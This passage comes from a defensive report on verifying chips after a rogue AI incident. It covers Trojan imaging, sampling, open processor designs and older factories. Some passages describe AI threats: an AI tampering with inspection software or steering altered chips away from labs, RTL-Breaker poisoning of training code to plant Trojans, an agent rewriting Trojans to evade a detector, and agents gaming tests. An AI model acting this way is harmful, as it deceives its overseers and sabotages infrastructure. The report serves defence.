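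Average similarity was about 0.35 to 0.37 at the three older nodes and 0.5 at 28 nm. Only one of the four libraries is at 28 nm, so that library may explain part of the increase, but the authors expect newer nodes to be worse because their cells have a more regular structure.

To defend against this, designers can tell their software not to use any gate that has a look-alike and to build the same functions from other gates. An attacker can still swap in one of the banned gates, but it will no longer resemble the gate it replaces. For the 28 nm processor, Dorschel and colleagues banned nine types of cell. The chip grew by 0.013%, and its timing and power use changed by less than 0.05%.

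Banning look-alike gates only protects chips that haven't been designed yet. It suits open designs because anyone can compute the scores from the drawings in an open process design kit and work out which gates to ban before paying for any chips. For chips that already contain look-alikes, the inspector can list every place where one occurs but can't tell from the pictures which gate is there.

### Changes to the doping

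Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, described Trojans that alter only the doping of transistors already in the design, leaving the shape of the circuit unchanged. Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans* reported, when an earlier version of the paper came out, that the group tried the idea on the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The altered circuit looks correct on every wiring layer, and comparing it with a clean chip under an optical microscope doesn't reveal the Trojan.

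Threatpost's headline was an overstatement. Dorschel and colleagues cite a 2014 reply by Sugawara and colleagues, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, as evidence that some kinds of electron microscopy make differences in doping visible. Seeing these differences could also help distinguish some look-alike gates. The layout file records where each dopant should go, so a laboratory that can see the doping can compare it with the file.

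The remaining difficulty is imaging a whole chip at this quality. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to be expensive and hard to do consistently, and they left it out of their study. A laboratory with limited time could reserve such imaging for the circuits where a few altered transistors would do the most damage, such as the random number generator that produces secret keys.

Electrical tests are a cheaper complement to imaging, and a laboratory can run them on every chip. But a Trojan that waits for a rare trigger will pass them. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues write in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* that at advanced nodes, natural variation between chips can hide the small physical effects of a Trojan. They also point out that many such tests compare the chip with a "golden" one that the tester assumes is clean, which makes little sense if the tester doesn't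 trust the factory.

### How long a whole processor takes

The four test chips were small. Basilisk, an open RISC-V processor that a later section describes, covers 34 mm². At the imaging rate for the 90 nm chip, it would take

34 mm² × (34 hours / 2.09 mm²) ≈ 553 hours

or about 23 days of continuous imaging on one microscope. The comparison software took two hours on the 90 nm chip, so it would add a day or two.

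This is probably too pessimistic for Basilisk, which is a 130 nm chip and so has larger features. If the pixel size could grow in proportion to the node, the picture would need only about half as many pixels and the job would take about 11 days. This estimate is uncertain, because the operator's settings evidently matter as much as the node. The 65 nm chip in the table took less time per square millimetre than the 90 nm chip. Ten laboratories could each photograph a tenth of the chip to finish sooner, or each photograph a whole chip so that more chips are checked.

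A defender could protect the analysis from a still-active AI by running it on an old laptop that has never been online. Dorschel and colleagues used a laptop with 16 GB of memory, and their slowest step, extracting the vias at 28 nm, took 20 hours. Manual review took another two to four hours per chip. The computer that runs the microscope is harder to replace because it comes with the instrument and the maker's software.

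A laboratory can measure how many changes it misses by repeating the red team's test, in which one person secretly edits a copy of the layout file and the others look for the edits. This test wouldn't expose a microscope whose software retouches the image only where the Trojan is. To detect that, the defender would want images of the same chip from a second microscope, preferably an older one from a different manufacturer.

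### How many chips to destroy

An SEM can only check a sample of each batch, so the defender has to decide how large the sample should be. Suppose that an attacker has altered a fraction p of a large batch. A chip picked at random is clean with probability 1 − p, and n chips are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the defender wants at least a probability c of picking an altered chip, then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c

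Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence when 1% of the chips are altered, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 298.07, so the defender has to destroy 299 chips.

| Share of chips altered | Chips to destroy for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that inspection always recognises an altered chip. If it recognises one only with probability d, then p × d replaces p. The first study found half of the swapped gates at 28 nm. If an inspector had a 50% chance of missing a Trojan, the number of chips to inspect would rise from 299 to 598. For a swap between perfect look-alikes, d is zero, and inspecting more chips would not reveal the change.

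One microscope would take about 19 years to inspect 299 chips the size of Basilisk at the 90 nm rate, but a defender often needs to inspect far fewer. In principle, one chip is enough to reveal a change to the design files or to every copy of the chip on a mask, and inspecting a second or third guards against mistakes.

A subtler attacker might edit only one of the copies of the chip on the mask. A mask has room for perhaps 20 copies of a chip this size, so one chip in 20 would be altered, and the formula gives a sample size of 59. The defender can cover every copy with only 20 chips by taking one from each position on the mask, provided the factory used the same masks throughout. This is easy while the chips are still on the wafer and their positions are known. To alter a smaller share, the attacker needs a second set of masks or a way to modify chips individually, and both would require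 substantial control over the factory.

Sampling offers little protection when the attacker needs to alter only one chip. If one chip in a batch of 10,000 is altered, a sample of 299 has only about a 3% chance of including it. To reach 95%, the defender would have to destroy 9,500 chips, leaving 500 to use. These figures also assume that the sample is random and that nobody tampers with the remaining chips afterwards. An AI with access to the warehouse's records could steer the altered chip away from the laboratory and towards its target. People should therefore choose the samples themselves, with dice if necessary, and carry them to the laboratory by hand.

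How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. An AI trying to get back into millions of ordinary machines would have to alter many chips, and sampling is good at detecting that. But one altered chip could be enough if it were in the computer that builds the software for all the others. The defender can repeat each build on several machines with chips from different batches, and use only the results on which they agree. The other option is to inspect the actual chip that will go into the build computer, in more detail than IRIS allows.

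### X-ray ptychography

X-rays pass through a whole chip, including the metal, so they can show both the gates and the wiring between them. The back-side SEM pictures don't show the upper wiring. The most detailed X-ray images come from ptychography.

Ptychography computes an image from scattered X-rays instead of forming it with a lens. The operator focuses an X-ray beam to a small spot and moves the chip through it in steps short enough that neighbouring spots overlap. At each step a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays. Since every part of the chip contributes to several patterns, a computer can work out the one image that fits them all. The operator repeats the scan at hundreds of angles, turning the chip slightly each time, and the computer combines the images into a three-dimensional model.

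The beam has to be intense and very regular, and so far the best results have needed a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Physics Today (2024) reports that a group at the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron near Zurich, reached a resolution of 4 nm, compared with about 15 nm in earlier work. The group replaced each long exposure with many short ones, which let it correct for a slight wobble in the beam. Collecting the data for one image took 40 hours. An upgrade then under way at the synchrotron could in theory cut this to about an hour.

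A newer experiment better shows what inspecting an ordinary commercial chip involves. Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues (2026), in *BeST*, scanned part of a 40 nm microcontroller at the PETRA III synchrotron in Hamburg. They took about half a million scattering patterns, 2,116 at each of 240 angles. The sharpest edges in the resulting image were about 23 nm wide, enough to see the lowest layer of wiring and the contacts beneath it. When the data were processed one angle at a time, as is usual, small errors in the recorded beam positions added up and produced streaks that made the image unusable. Fitting a single three-dimensional model to all the angles at once solved this.

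The model covers 4,800 × 4,800 × 700 points spaced 8.8 nm apart, or a patch of chip about 42 µm on each side and 6 µm deep. Calculating it took 35 hours on one Nvidia H200, a high-end AI processor. A chip of 34 mm² contains about 19,000 such patches, so at that rate the calculation alone would take one processor 76 years, or a thousand of them about four weeks. It would also rely on AI processors, which would be among the least trusted machines after a rogue AI incident.

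Scanning is also slow. Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022) recorded two-dimensional scans at up to 273 µm² per second in *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*. At that speed, one view of a 34 mm² chip would take about 35 hours, and 240 views would take nearly a year. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) say in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that X-ray methods are too slow for inspecting microchips on a large scale. They are working on scans that use a chip's flat, layered structure to collect less data.

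For now, a synchrotron can check small regions of a few very important chips. The method can still damage a chip, although it is usually described as non-destructive. Gruen and colleagues thinned their chip from the back first, and Aidukas and colleagues list radiation damage among the problems they want to reduce. The chip can also stay flat while the beam passes through at a slant, as *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes for a 16 nm chip at the Swiss Light Source. But some viewing angles are then missing, which makes features ambiguous in the vertical direction. X-rays probably won't reveal doping either, because even heavily doped silicon contains only about one foreign atom in a hundred, which hardly changes how it bends X-rays.

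A still-active AI is a more serious problem for X-ray imaging than for an SEM. The raw detector data look nothing like a chip, and a long calculation is needed to turn them into a picture, so nobody can check the picture against the data by eye. The accelerator also depends on a large network of computers. There are only a few dozen synchrotrons in the world, which makes them easy to target.

Imaging older chips may not require a synchrotron. *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (Levine, Alpert and colleagues, 2023) describes a machine that fires electrons at a thin layer of platinum on the chip itself, producing X-rays from a spot 100 nm wide. The machine reconstructed part of a 130 nm chip in three dimensions without that part being cut out. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray* (2026) reports a resolution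 of about 77 nm for chip wiring, also with a laboratory source. The centres of neighbouring wires on a 130 nm chip are usually at least 260 nm apart, so this resolution is enough to separate them. If such instruments become fast enough to image a whole chip, defenders could trace the wiring of a 130 nm processor and then use that same processor.

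## Open chip designs, design kits and RISC-V processors

Every comparison in the previous section starts with a layout file that the defender believes is clean. Outsiders can't get that file for an ordinary commercial chip, but for a few open processors, anyone can download it, along with the source code and the tools that turned that code into the layout. These processors are slow by modern standards, but a defender can trace them from readable source to finished layout.

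### What each open layer lets a defender check

PicoRV32, a small open RISC-V processor, has about 3,000 lines of RTL. An engineer could read all of it in a few days and ask what each line is for. Larger processors are much harder to read, and reading one is impossible if its source is secret.

Yosys, the most widely used open synthesis tool, translates RTL into a netlist of gates. A defender can repeat the translation on another computer and use a separate program to prove that the netlist and the RTL compute the same thing. OpenROAD, an open layout tool, then places the gates and draws the wires. The defender can extract a netlist from the finished layout and compare it with the one from Yosys. A gate added during layout would show up as a mismatch.

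This last comparison needs an open PDK, because the PDK contains the drawing of what is inside each standard cell. Without those drawings, the defender has to trust the foundry that a cell labelled as a NAND gate is one. Scheffler, Sauter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Basilisk* that when all of these layers are open, outsiders can reproduce the layout, audit how the designers made it and confirm that it matches the RTL.

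One closed step usually remains. Linux Pro Magazine's *Changing the Chip Industry* says that foundries insist on a final check with a commercial program, such as Siemens's Calibre, before they start production. The risk is limited because the program only has to read the layout file. A compromised program could reject a good design or pass a faulty one, but the defender would still have the original file and its hash.

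### The open kits

Foundries traditionally released process design kits (PDKs) only to customers who signed secrecy agreements. *Open-source PDKs and EDA tooling recommendations* (Multanen, Karkee and colleagues, 2026) dates the first open kit for a real production line to 2020, when Google and the US foundry SkyWater published SKY130. GlobalFoundries followed with GF180MCU, and IHP, a German research foundry, published SG13G2 in 2023. The Chinese foundry ICsprout released the newest kit in October 2025.

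| Kit | Foundry | Smallest transistor feature | Ready-made memory blocks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKY130 | SkyWater (US) | 150 nm | yes | in use |
| GF180MCU | GlobalFoundries (US) | 280 nm | yes | in use |
| SG13G2 | IHP (Germany) | 130 nm | yes | in use |
| ICsprout 55 | ICsprout (China) | 55 nm | not at release | preview, for test chips only |

Memory limits what people can build with these kits. AnySilicon lists four sizes of memory block in GF180MCU, and the largest holds 512 bytes. A 16 KiB cache, which is small for a processor that runs Linux, would take 32 of the largest blocks.

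The ICsprout kit would allow faster chips, but ICsprout forbids using it for mass production because it hasn't passed full testing in silicon. ICsprout planned a first run of test chips for December 2025. The kit did not yet include memory blocks or the circuit that generates a fast clock. Without memory blocks, designers have to build caches out of flip-flops, which take up far more area.

At the other extreme, *Trustless TEE*, a list of open kits on Flashbots' forum, includes LibreSilicon, a 1 µm kit. A light microscope could show the full circuit of a chip with features that large, but Multanen and colleagues don't include LibreSilicon among the kits that a foundry will manufacture from.

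The tools could already handle smaller features. Linux Pro Magazine reports that companies have used OpenROAD for commercial chips at nodes from 180 nm down to 12 nm. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) lists the lack of advanced open kits among the main remaining obstacles, along with the analogue circuits that drive fast connections between chips. A foundry could remove the first obstacle by publishing files it already has. Presumably only a government order or a serious emergency would make one do so at 22 nm or below.

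### Basilisk: a Linux computer on an open 130 nm chip

Basilisk, from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna, is the best example of what designers can build with the open kits today. It combines CVA6, an open 64-bit RISC-V core, with everything else a small computer needs, including a video output, four USB ports and an SD card interface. All the software that runs from reset until Linux starts is also open. PULP Platform's *Are open source digital design flows ready for mainstream?* (2024) gives the design time as six months.

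Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2025) measured the finished chip in *Basilisk*. It covers 34 mm² on IHP's 130 nm process and runs at 62 MHz at its nominal 1.2 volts. Raising the voltage to 1.64 volts increases the speed to 102 MHz, though running a chip so far above its nominal voltage usually shortens its life. For comparison, the first Pentium PCs of 1993 ran at 60 and 66 MHz.

The chip would have been much slower without improvements to the tools. Where the source code selected a few bits from a longer row, Yosys had been generating a shifter that could move the row by any amount. Scheffler and colleagues made it generate a simple selector instead, which cut the logic area by 22%. They also gave the software a precomputed table of near-optimal circuits for small six-input functions. This reduced the area by another 21% and nearly halved the time signals took to cross the longest chain of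 gates. Together with better arithmetic circuits, these changes raised the estimated clock speed after synthesis from 33 to 77 MHz. Tuning OpenROAD then shrank the chip from 39 to 34 mm².

These gains help a defender who is stuck with an old factory, because better software more than doubled the estimated speed on the same production line. The open tools still produce worse results than commercial ones. Scheffler and colleagues put their best results within 50% of a commercial synthesis tool's. In tests by Multanen and colleagues, commercial tools made CVA6 8.3% smaller than the open tools did, and a different kind of processor 31.7% smaller.

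The open tools also limit inspection because Yosys can't add a scan chain, the test path that Huang's self-test relies on to expose hidden changes. An experimental tool called Difetto can, but Multanen and colleagues report that its developers have confirmed it only for SKY130.

Basilisk has only 114 KiB of memory on the chip. Its main memory is in one or two separate HyperRAM chips, which exchange data with the processor at up to 124 MB per second, hundreds of times slower than the memory in a modern PC. The HyperRAM chips are ordinary commercial parts, so their designs are not open. Even if a defender checks Basilisk thoroughly, all of the computer's programs still pass through these chips.

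### Smaller and faster open cores

Many jobs don't need Linux. Ibex is a widely used open core for microcontrollers, the small self-contained computers that read sensors and switch motors on and off. The ETH group built a microcontroller called MLEM with the tools it had tuned for Basilisk. MLEM runs at 80 MHz and covers 5 mm². One electron microscope could photograph it in about three and a half days, compared with 23 days for Basilisk at the same imaging rate. If the goal is to get water pumps and electrical switches working again, chips like this are probably the better place to start.

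XiangShan, developed largely at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is at the fast end of open processors. Like other fast processors, it starts several instructions at once and runs them out of order when that saves time. Its speed also depends on a modern factory. *From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of the manufacturing process on the Berkeley Out-of-Order Machine (BOOM), an open processor of the same kind. The same BOOM design, synthesized for two processes, had an estimated clock speed of 70 MHz with the open SKY130 kit and 1.02 GHz with a secret 16 nm kit, nearly fifteen times as fast.

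| Design | Node | Design kit | Clock speed | Runs Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLEM | 130 nm | open | 80 MHz, measured | no |
| Basilisk | 130 nm | open | 62 MHz, measured | yes |
| BOOM | 130 nm | open | 70 MHz, estimated | yes |
| BOOM | 16 nm | secret | 1.02 GHz, estimated | yes |

BOOM at 130 nm would still do more work than Basilisk in each clock cycle. But the version in the table has a 4 MB cache, 64 times the size of Basilisk's largest, and would need a very big chip on such an old process. Manufacturing XiangShan or BOOM on a modern node provides the speed but means giving up the open kit, and with it the published layout file.

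### The Baochip-1x compromise

Bunnie Studios' *Baochip-1x* describes Huang's 22 nm chip of the same name, made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. The chip has a 350 MHz RISC-V processor, four smaller processors for input and output, 2 MiB of working memory and 4 MiB of permanent storage. Huang chose a package that leaves the back of the silicon open to infrared inspection. A board with the chip costs $9.50.

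Huang could afford this because the chip belongs mainly to another company, Crossbar, which had spare room on its design and let him add his own processors. Crossbar's and Baochip's versions of the chip use the same masks. On Baochip's version, the factory blows fuses to permanently disable Crossbar's Arm processor, which is a closed design.

According to Bunnie Studios, the source is public for everything that can compute on data. On its sales page, Huang's company, Baochip, says only that "most" of it is public. The closed parts are the bus that carries data around the chip, the circuits that drive the USB port, and analogue parts such as the voltage regulators. Huang calls these "wires" because whatever goes in at one end should come out unchanged at the other.

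Huang would prefer a fully open chip, but he thinks it could take more than a decade before such chips can compete on price. Until then, developers who want memory protection on a small chip have to write for Arm's proprietary system, and each program they write makes it harder to switch. If they start writing for a mostly open chip today, they can later move to fully open chips without rewriting their software. He argues that software creates the demand for chips, so waiting for perfect hardware before writing the software would delay the hardware too.

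The obvious objection is that parts of the chip are closed. A bus handles every instruction and every secret key, so a particular value could trigger a malicious one to send a copy of a key somewhere else. Huang concedes that nobody can definitively rule this out, and suggests testing the closed blocks from outside to check that data passes through unchanged. Such tests would catch a bus that misbehaves often. But if the trigger were a single 64-bit value, trying every possibility at one per clock cycle would take about 1,700 years. The disabled Arm processor is another concern, because the claim that every working processor on the chip is open is true only if the fuses did disable it.

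Publishing the source has already let an outsider question the design. A reader commented under Huang's announcement that Crossbar's encryption circuit seemed to hide its power consumption with a method that researchers had shown in 2005 to be insecure. Huang replied that he hadn't reviewed that block, and Crossbar later published a defence of its choices. The reader would have had nothing to examine if the chip had been closed, but the comment came after the factory had made the chips.

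A defender recovering from an AI attack might weigh these options differently from Huang. His estimate of a decade is for open chips to become commercially competitive, which hardly matters to someone who needs any trustworthy chip at all, and Basilisk already exists. The Baochip-1x has the advantage of quantity, because it doesn't depend on a shared test run and Huang says the supply chain could produce millions. It would suit jobs where a hidden flaw in the bus would do limited harm.

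### Design tools on suspect computers

An AI that wanted to alter an open chip could attack the computers that process the public source, without changing the source itself. Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, added Trojans to the finished layout of a 65 nm chip with four encryption circuits and estimated that the whole attack takes a little over an hour. The Trojans leaked the secret key through the chip's power consumption and worked in every sample tested.

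*HeisenTrojans* (2023) describes chip design files that exploit a bug in a design tool to take over the computer running it. A defender who downloads an open processor design to check it could infect a clean machine just by opening the file.

Reading the source code of Yosys or OpenROAD isn't enough to tell whether the installed program is safe. *Self-Hosting (Almost) All The Way Down* (Somlo, 2023) describes the problem, which Ken Thompson made famous. A compiler turns source code into a program the computer can run, and a malicious compiler can insert a Trojan into whatever it compiles, including the next version of itself. The Trojan therefore persists even though every line of source is clean.

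The remedy is diverse double-compiling, which Wheeler described in detail. The defender compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting program should behave like the suspect compiler, but its binary will differ because a different compiler produced it. The defender then uses this program to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final binary should match it bit for bit. If they differ, someone may have tampered with the suspect compiler. The test fails if the attacker has put the same Trojan in both compilers, which is unlikely for human attackers but more plausible for an AI that has been inside many software companies. A very old compiler would be the safest choice for the second one.

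Chip layouts are harder to compare than programs. Two layout tools will put the same gates in different places, so their files never match, and the defender has to compare what the circuits do instead. Few independent open tools are available, either. *iEDA* (2023) presents a Chinese layout toolkit that has produced a working 110 nm processor, but it still uses Yosys for synthesis, so a Trojan in Yosys would affect both toolchains being compared.

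Another approach is to make the process exactly repeatable, so that laboratories in different countries can run the same tools on the same source and compare hashes of the results. *Reproducibility in open-source RISC-V HW flows* (Kourzanov and Anmol, 2026) did this for the tests and simulations of CVA6 but left layout for future work. Even if layout were repeatable too, comparing hashes would only reveal a computer that behaved differently from the others. If every laboratory had installed the same compromised copy of OpenROAD, they would all produce the same bad layout and their hashes would match.

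The simplest way to protect the chip design tools may be to run them on old computers. Sauter and colleagues used a server processor from the early 2010s. Synthesis of Basilisk took about two hours and only 7.4 GB of memory, and layout took a day. A server of that age predates any AI capable of such an attack, so if it has stayed offline, the main remaining risk is the software. The defender would want copies of the tools and the source stored before the attack. Basilisk couldn't do this work because its memory chips hold far too little.

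### Proving that the source is correct

None of these precautions help if the AI altered the source before anyone made a copy. Testing is unlikely to find a change that takes effect only after a rare sequence of instructions, but a formal proof can find it because it covers every possible input. The defender states what the processor should do and then proves that the RTL always does it.

Until recently, such proofs took specialists months or years. In November 2026, *QiMeng-TheoremV* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents had proved in 13 hours that the PicoRV32 processor matches the official RISC-V specification. PicoRV32 spends several clock cycles on each instruction, while the specification treats an instruction as a single step. The agents therefore wrote an intermediate model that behaves like the processor but completes each instruction in a single step. They proved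 that the processor matches this model and that the model matches the specification. Without an intermediate model, the agents ran out of time after 24 hours.

Nobody needs to read the full proof, which is 77,580 lines long, because a program called Lean checks each step. If Lean and the computer it runs on are sound, even an untrustworthy AI can write the proof, since Lean will reject any invalid step. People still have to read the statement that the agents proved.

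The agents also found a real bug. RISC-V has an instruction called FENCE, which controls the order of memory accesses and contains a field that processors must ignore. PicoRV32 treated the field as a register number and wrote zero to that register. This was presumably an honest mistake, but it behaves very much like a Trojan, because the processor works correctly until a program uses a form of an instruction that ordinary software avoids.

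The proof covers the 38 basic instructions, and it would not reveal a circuit that leaks secrets through power consumption or timing. Cao and colleagues also had to translate the RTL into Lean's language, and they tested the translator but did not prove it correct. The specification can also be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports one bug in the formal RISC-V specification and another in the software that translates it for Lean, both found while using AI agents to verify a small operating system.

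Faster processors are harder to prove correct. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor* (Lee and Kang, 2026) presents the first proof for a design with several out-of-order cores. AI agents wrote most of the proof from specifications that Lee and Kang designed. The design has no caches and starts only one instruction at a time, so it is much simpler than XiangShan. Cao and colleagues proved some of XiangShan's arithmetic circuits correct, which suggests that defenders may have to verify large processors one part at a time.

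### Processors written by AI

AI agents can also design a processor. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word description of a simple RISC-V core and had a finished layout 12 hours later. The estimated clock speed was 1.48 GHz, but the agent used a fictional 7 nm design kit meant for research, so no factory could make the chip. The team checked the core by running programs on a simulation of it and comparing the results with those from a standard RISC-V simulator.

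Cui and colleagues had agents work on BOOM for just under a month. The agents studied where the processor lost time, rewrote parts of the RTL and tested the results without human help. With the SKY130 kit, the new design runs a standard set of programs 2.34 times as fast as the original and takes up 33% more area. It completes 85% more instructions per clock cycle, and its clock is 27% faster.

When the researchers tried the new design on the secret 16 nm process, its slowest path was about 14% longer than the original's. The agents had never seen the process's design kit, because its secrecy agreement doesn't allow it. The new design should still be about 1.6 times as fast as the original there, but the agents could only tune the clock properly for a process with an open kit.

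For a defender with an old factory and few engineers, this is a big gain, but it is hard to know whether the new design is safe. Agents often find ways to score well on a test without doing the intended task, so Cui and colleagues kept their tests where the agents couldn't change them. They also ran more than 30 trillion instructions on the finished design. That is strong evidence against ordinary bugs but weak evidence against a Trojan, because an AI could choose a trigger that no test program would contain.

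A model could also have been corrupted without its owner knowing. Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri (2026), in *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems*, describe an attack called RTL-Breaker, which hides bad examples in the public code used to train models. The examples link a rare word, such as "secure", to a flawed circuit. An engineer who later asks the model for a secure design may receive one that contains a Trojan but can still pass the usual functional tests. The best AI tool for finding Trojans in their review does very well on known examples. But in another experiment, an agent kept rewriting its Trojans to get them past a detector, and succeeded 83% of the time.

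After an AI attack, it would be much safer to use AI for proofs than for designs, because Lean can check a proof no matter who wrote it. A processor that an AI has redesigned needs a new proof before anyone relies on it, and nobody has yet produced a proof that covers the whole core of a design as complex as BOOM.

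## Making chips on older production lines

Every open design kit that a foundry will currently accept for production is for an old process, at about 130 or 180 nm. Factories of this generation mostly use 200 mm (8-inch) wafers.

### From layout file to packaged chip

A mask maker copies each layer of the layout onto a chrome-coated glass plate, leaving gaps where light should pass. SkyWater lists 30 to 34 mask steps for the 130 nm process behind its SKY130 kit. *Mask Layer Numbering*, part of the documentation for GlobalFoundries' open GF180MCU kit, lists 33 masks, six of them optional. The early masks mark where transistors will sit, shape their polysilicon gates and select areas for doping. Nearly half of the masks form the metal wiring and the connections between its layers.

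The factory repeats much the same steps for each mask, according to the engineering site EmbeddedRelated. Machines clean the wafer and, for some layers, cover it with a thin film of metal, oxide or silicon. They coat it with photoresist, a chemical that changes where ultraviolet light strikes it, and shine the light through the mask. A rinse removes part of the resist, and the rest works as a stencil. An etching machine removes the film where the resist is gone, or an ion implanter fires dopant atoms into the exposed silicon. The factory then strips off the remaining resist, may heat the wafer in a furnace to repair its crystal structure, and measures the result.

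After the last layer, a tester touches fine needles to the pads of every chip on the wafer and records which chips work. A saw then cuts the wafer up, and an assembly plant packages the working chips and tests them again.

Wafers spend most of this time waiting for a free machine. Factories measure their speed in days per mask layer, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gives 1 to 1.5 days as the average and 0.8 as the best. Older factories have been slower. EmbeddedRelated cites a University of California study of five factories with 200 mm wafers, which took 1.4 to 2.8 days per layer in 1999 and 2000. For a chip with 32 mask layers,

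32 layers × 1.4 to 2.8 days per layer ≈ 45 to 90 days

Packaging and testing can add up to six weeks.

Factories could finish each batch sooner if they accepted lower output. Under Little's law, the average time a batch spends in the factory equals the number of batches in progress divided by the number started each month. In Semiconductor Engineering's example, a factory that has 12,000 batches in progress and starts 4,000 a month takes an average of three months to finish each one. Having fewer batches in progress shortens the queues but leaves some expensive machines idle. In an emergency, managers could move trusted processors to the front of every queue. At 0.8 days per layer, a chip with 32 layers would take about 26 days.

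Making the masks probably adds about a week. Semiconductor Engineering reports a survey of mask makers that found an average of 7.28 days for a 28 nm mask, and masks for older nodes are simpler. They are also much cheaper. A 28 nm set cost about $2 million in 2016, according to lecture slides by Baas. Metacast's *Building wafer.space with Tim Ansell* puts a complete SkyWater run, presumably including masks, at $200,000 to $300,000.

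### How long recent runs took

Shuttle organisers publish their dates, so these estimates can be compared with real runs. wafer.space, a Singapore company founded by former Google engineer Tim Ansell, planned to send its first set of designs to GlobalFoundries on 5 December 2025. It expected the wafers back at the end of February and planned to ship chips to customers on 15 March.

The company's later posts seem to contradict one another. On 19 April, W and Ansell (2026) reported in *Wafers received, sorting robot progress* that they had received the wafers, already cut into chips, and would start shipping that week. But on 28 May, Ansell (2026) announced in *Run 1 Wafers Have arrived* that the wafers were back after 12 weeks at GlobalFoundries. Meanwhile, the sales page for wafer.space's second run still described the first run as in fabrication.

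The first wafers had probably arrived some time before the May post announced them. The post also told customers that they should already have received samples, so the wafers can't have just arrived. Twelve weeks from 5 December is 27 February, which matches the original plan, and the sales page opened on 1 March and was probably never updated. If so, GlobalFoundries finished on time, and cutting, shipping and sorting took about seven more weeks. GlobalFoundries may instead have started late. In either case, the chips were in Singapore within 19 weeks of the date for handing over the designs.

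Other services expect to take longer. Tiny Tapeout (2025), which sells small plots on shared chips, sent designs for a SKY130 run in September 2025 and expected chips in February 2026 and finished boards around April. Cadence, which makes chip design software, also organises SKY130 runs, and Design & Reuse lists one as lasting from January to July 2026. Tower Semiconductor's *2026 MPW schedule* (2026) allows 164 to 191 days for its ordinary 180 nm runs and eight months for 130 nm. *Low Cost Open Source MPW Access with IHP 130nm BiCMOS OpenPDK* (Grabinski, 2025) gives about six months for IHP's plain digital process and eight for the version with extra high-speed transistors.

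| Run | Node | From layout files to chips | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| wafer.space, first run | 180 nm | up to 19 weeks | from dated posts |
| Tiny Tapeout, September 2025 | 130 nm | about 5 months | forecast |
| Cadence, January 2026 | 130 nm | about 6 months | forecast |
| Tower | 180 nm | 5.4 to 6.3 months | schedule |
| Tower | 130 nm | 8 months | schedule |
| IHP | 130 nm | 6 to 8 months | quoted |

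A designer who misses a deadline also has to wait for the next run. SkyWater's own 130 nm shuttle runs in early 2026 were three months apart.

### Prices and the closure of Efabless

The cheapest service for a thousand chips is currently wafer.space. Its *GF180MCU Run 3* lists $8,000 for 1,000 chips of up to 20 mm² and $3,000 for 1,000 chips a quarter of that size, with $1,000 off for early orders. Mounting the chips on small circuit boards costs another $1,500 per thousand. Prices elsewhere are for prototypes. SkyWater's *Lowering Barriers to Silicon* gives $10,000 for 40 bare chips from Cadence's service. IHP charges €1,000 to €1,500 per square millimetre for its plain digital process and delivers 20 chips, so an order for a processor the size of Basilisk, the open chip that runs Linux, would cost €34,000 to €51,000.

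Quantity matters to a defender who has to destroy chips to inspect them. Taking apart 20 chips would use up the whole IHP order. Detecting tampering with 1% of a batch requires destroying 299 chips, which would leave 701 from an order of 1,000. Basilisk is too big for wafer.space's largest slot, and it would be even bigger on wafer.space's 180 nm process, GF180. Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space* estimates that GF180 will fit only about half as many gates into the same area as SKY130. Smaller processors do fit, and the first run included KianV, a 32-bit RISC-V design that can run Linux.

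Most designers used to get their SKY130 chips through Efabless, a company that bought whole production runs from SkyWater and divided each into about 40 slots. In 2021, Business Wire reported its prices as $9,750 for 100 packaged chips, or $20 each for 1,000. Efabless shut down in early 2025 after a funding round fell through. Tiny Tapeout's *Efabless shuts down* reports that one of Tiny Tapeout's runs was then waiting for packaging and another was still in SkyWater's factory. By September, Tiny Tapeout had received 200 chips from the first run and thought the second would probably never be finished. It cancelled a third run.

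The replacements for Efabless are fragile too. Two of its former managers started ChipFoundry to restore the SKY130 runs, but Tiny Tapeout warns that each run goes ahead only if customers fill at least half of the slots. IHP lends the chips from its publicly funded runs for up to two years, and only within the EU and Switzerland. Customers paid only $55,500 in total for wafer.space's first run.

SkyWater's factory kept working throughout. The weak point was a small company between the foundry and its customers. A government that needed processors urgently could bypass that company by paying for a whole run, and could probably change foundries as well. By April 2025 Tiny Tapeout had moved most of the stranded digital designs to IHP's process, because software could generate a new layout from the same RTL. Designs with hand-drawn analogue circuits couldn't be moved this way.

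### How many chips the old factories could make

For a wafer of diameter d and a chip of area A, engineers estimate the number of whole chips as

N = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a chip, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. For Basilisk on a 200 mm wafer, this gives

N = π × 200² / (4 × 34) − π × 200 / √(2 × 34) ≈ 924 − 76 = 848

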